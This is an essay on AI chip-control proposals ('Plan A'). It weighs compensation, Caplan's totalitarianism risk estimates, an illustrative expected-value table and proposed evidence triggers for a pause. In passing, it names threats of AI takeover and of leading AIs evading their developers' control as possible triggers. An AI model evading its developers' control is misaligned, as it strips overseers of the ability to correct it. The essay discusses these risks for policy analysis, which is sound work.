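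Compensation would depend on who loses what. The largest AI companies resemble the factory owner, so they would have a weak claim to compensation for the profits they would lose if superintelligence were forbidden. A university laboratory with 20 chips is closer to the driver with epilepsy. If the draft treaty required the laboratory to move its chips to a monitored site, the government could pay for the move and for the inconvenience of remote use. Money can't easily make up for a law firm's loss of confidentiality, so controls that expose conversations are the hardest to justify on this test. Plan A would pay a growing "Citizen's Dividend", but it would go to all Americans, whether or not they had lost anything because of the controls.

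Nozick wrote that he was "not completely comfortable" relying on a principle whose details he had not worked out. The tests can show which controls most need defending, but they can't settle close cases.

### Caplan on lasting tyranny

Compensation could cover the ordinary burdens of chip controls, but not the loss if the controls helped to create a tyranny. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarianism belongs on the list of global catastrophes beside pandemics and asteroids.

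Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan thinks their short duration was largely luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Communist rule was very secure even while they were starving millions of people. The Soviet Union and China changed because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

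Those leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state can hide this by cutting itself off, but it then stops learning from other countries and becomes easier to conquer. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because its officials couldn't compare it with a better country and it would have no rivals to fall behind.

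Caplan is less worried about surveillance than many libertarians. He points out that after Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without telescreens. He thinks the main danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the ruling party, so he worries more about brain scans that could expose sceptics and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI may have weakened his case for worrying less about surveillance, because software that reads years of an official's messages might do part of what he expected from brain scans.

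He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much weight he puts on political centralisation.

Caplan also thinks that fear of other catastrophes could help bring about totalitarianism. "Overblown doomsday worries" might persuade countries to unite under a world government, which might later become totalitarian. Such a government could also make other disasters more likely, because its officials would be afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan notes that even the Khmer Rouge left 75 per cent of Cambodians alive, but he suggests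 that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction".

Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he believes the twentieth century showed that people underrate moderation and inaction. He says countries that "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich, while those that waged total war on it often starved. This is good evidence against grand plans to remake society, but weaker evidence for doing nothing about a danger that might leave nobody alive to correct the mistake.

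Plan A would not create a world government, so on Caplan's figures it should be much safer than a plan that did. But it would still give two governments joint control over nearly all the world's AI chips. Caplan thought a few totalitarian states could be almost as stable as a single one, as in George Orwell's *1984*, because none of them would show the others a better way to live. The plan would therefore be much more dangerous if both governments became totalitarian than if one stayed free.

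Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. In a footnote in the chapter, Caplan called it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on the technology long enough to do so. The AI Futures Project fears that a tiny group could subjugate everyone else within months. If that fear is right, controls could reduce the risk of tyranny as well as extinction.

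### A worked comparison

Caplan wants people to put probabilities on such dangers because someone who calls two risks "serious" may think that one has a 2 per cent chance of happening and the other only 0.1 per cent. Leaving aside the ordinary costs of regulation, controls are worth having if:

catastrophe risk removed × loss from catastrophe > tyranny risk added × loss from tyranny

The numbers below are invented. Both columns assume that lasting tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, and that controls would halve the risk of catastrophe but add 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny.

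| | Dangerous superintelligence is likely soon | Dangerous superintelligence is unlikely soon |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk without controls | 20% | 1% |
| Catastrophe risk removed | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Tyranny risk added | 2 points | 2 points |
| Loss from either disaster | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss avoided | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss added | 2 | 2 |
| Are the controls worth it? | Yes | No |

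The columns differ only in the starting risk of catastrophe, but that difference determines whether the controls are worthwhile. The controls break even at a starting risk of 4 per cent. The result depends less on how bad tyranny would be. In the left-hand column, the controls would stop being worthwhile only if tyranny were more than five times as bad as extinction.

The other inputs can still change the result. If controls added 12 points to the risk of tyranny, they would fail even in the left-hand column. The backfire argument is, in effect, that this increase would be large, at least for severe controls. If controls made tyranny less likely, as Plan A's supporters hope, they would pass in both columns.

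How well the controls work also matters. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares doubts that Plan A would succeed as written, though he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down. If the plan removed only a twentieth of a 20 per cent risk, it would remove 1 percentage point of risk and add 2. A person can therefore be sure that superintelligence is near and still reject a particular plan.

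One reader of Mowshowitz's post observed that smaller disasters, such as mass cyberattacks, might justify a pause even if superintelligence is unlikely. Reducing the risk of these disasters does add to the benefit of a pause, but much less than reducing the risk of extinction. If a disaster is one-hundredth as bad as extinction, cutting its risk by 20 percentage points adds only as much benefit as cutting extinction risk by 0.2 points.

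Many libertarians would object to weighing the two risks by total harm, because Nozick's theory does not let a government violate one person's rights whenever doing so would reduce that total. For them, the comparison can show that controls are not worth having, but even if it favors controls, a government would still have to keep them narrow and compensate the people they restrict.

### Forecasts or political fears

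Mowshowitz thinks the dispute is mainly about how high the risk from AI is to begin with. He sees a "remarkably high correlation" between equating chip controls with dystopia and not expecting superintelligence soon. Séb Krier disagrees. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, he says reactions to such proposals depend less on how seriously people take powerful AI than on whether they most fear a takeover by AIs, a takeover by companies or the abuse of power by governments.

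Mowshowitz replies that Krier is asking about the wrong kind of AI. Someone who expects progress to slow sharply once machines match humans would naturally judge any plan mostly by how officials could abuse it. Mowshowitz thinks it is much harder for someone who expects machines far beyond humans to judge a plan that way, though they might still decide that it adds too little safety to justify its drawbacks.

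The correlation doesn't settle the argument, because the influence could run either way. A low forecast makes controls look pointless, but distrust of government may also make people reluctant to accept a forecast that seems to call for more government. Mowshowitz himself suspects this sometimes happens. If so, Krier is partly right about why people disagree, even when they argue only about forecasts. Forecasts also can't explain all the opposition, because people who make the backfire argument often take AI risk seriously.

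The journalist Timothy B. Lee identifies another disagreement, over what superintelligence could do. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. Someone could expect superintelligence in 2030 and still belong in the right-hand column because they believe laws, institutions and physical limits would constrain it.

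A better test is to ask people what would change their minds. Ramez Naam wants evidence of explosive progress and a risk of losing control, signs that AIs might plausibly want to do harm, and a believable model of how AI could improve itself explosively through software alone. He thinks such explosive improvement is improbable because each step should bring smaller returns.

Mowshowitz answers that plenty of good models exist and that Naam rejects them. In his experience, sceptics raise their standard whenever somebody meets it. He also notes that Plan A's forecast doesn't depend on software alone. This last point is a good one, since an AI that improved with the help of new chips and robots could be just as dangerous. But the complaint about shifting standards is unfair until Naam has named a specific result and then ignored it.

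Vitalik Buterin is unusual in saying that his politics would depend on his forecast for AI and that he doesn't have one. In his November post, he describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to bring a change as big as the industrial revolution or the internet, and so wants everyone to share in it. The other thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and is appalled that companies are still racing to build it.

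With the invented numbers above, a person should support controls if they think there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that the left-hand column describes the world. The threshold is low because the controls do much more good in one case than harm in the other. Mowshowitz mentions a similar argument, that Plan A's downsides are so small compared with its benefits that people needn't be confident about superintelligence to support it. He doesn't think this is obvious, because the downsides would be real in either world.

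### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Someone who doesn't know which world they are in may prefer to wait for evidence. In comments on Plan A that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin proposes that both sides agree now on what would count as evidence. His suggested triggers are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25 per cent, and an incident involving small autonomous killing machines. If enough of these happened within a set time, everyone would become "much more open-minded" about a slowdown or pause.

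Both sides could accept this, because people who think the danger is exaggerated would expect the triggers not to happen and people who worry about AI would expect them to. Whoever turned out to be right would have a stronger claim to be heard. Buterin would like social media to help people find such bargains without relying on governments or chief executives, though he concedes that this is probably naive.

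Mowshowitz says he would love such a deal if it were credible, but asks who would make it and why anyone would expect the parties to honour it. He says people have rushed past many things they once considered obvious red lines.

How much this matters depends on how likely a person thinks the dangerous world is. Suppose that waiting has no other drawback and that the triggers happen only in the dangerous world. For someone who gives each column of the table a 50 per cent chance, waiting then beats acting immediately only if governments have at least an 81 per cent chance of responding in time. For someone who gives the dangerous world a 20 per cent chance, 25 per cent is enough. The proposal therefore makes more sense for sceptics than for people who are already worried, who have the most reason to share Mowshowitz's doubts.

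Buterin's triggers also need work. Unemployment of 25 per cent could mean that AI had transformed the economy or that there was a severe depression, but it wouldn't show that anyone was losing control of AI. A pandemic might have nothing to do with AI. More importantly, an AI could become uncontrollable before any of the triggers was met. Evidence that leading AIs were evading their developers' control, or were speeding up AI research by an agreed amount, would be more directly related to the danger, if outside auditors could measure it.

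A promise to be open-minded is also so vague that no one could tell whether it had been broken. A law could instead specify the response to each trigger, such as a six-month cap on the largest training runs, and name an independent body to decide whether the trigger had occurred. Legislators could still repeal the law, but they would have to do it in public.

This would require some preparation, because governments can't quickly limit chips they have never counted. But preparing too much would recreate the "turnkey totalitarianism" that Bostrom warned about. As a compromise, governments could create the chip register now and leave licensing, workload inspections and remote shutdown to a later law that could take effect only after a trigger. The register could expire on a fixed date if no trigger had occurred, which would give a sceptic like Naam something in return for signing.
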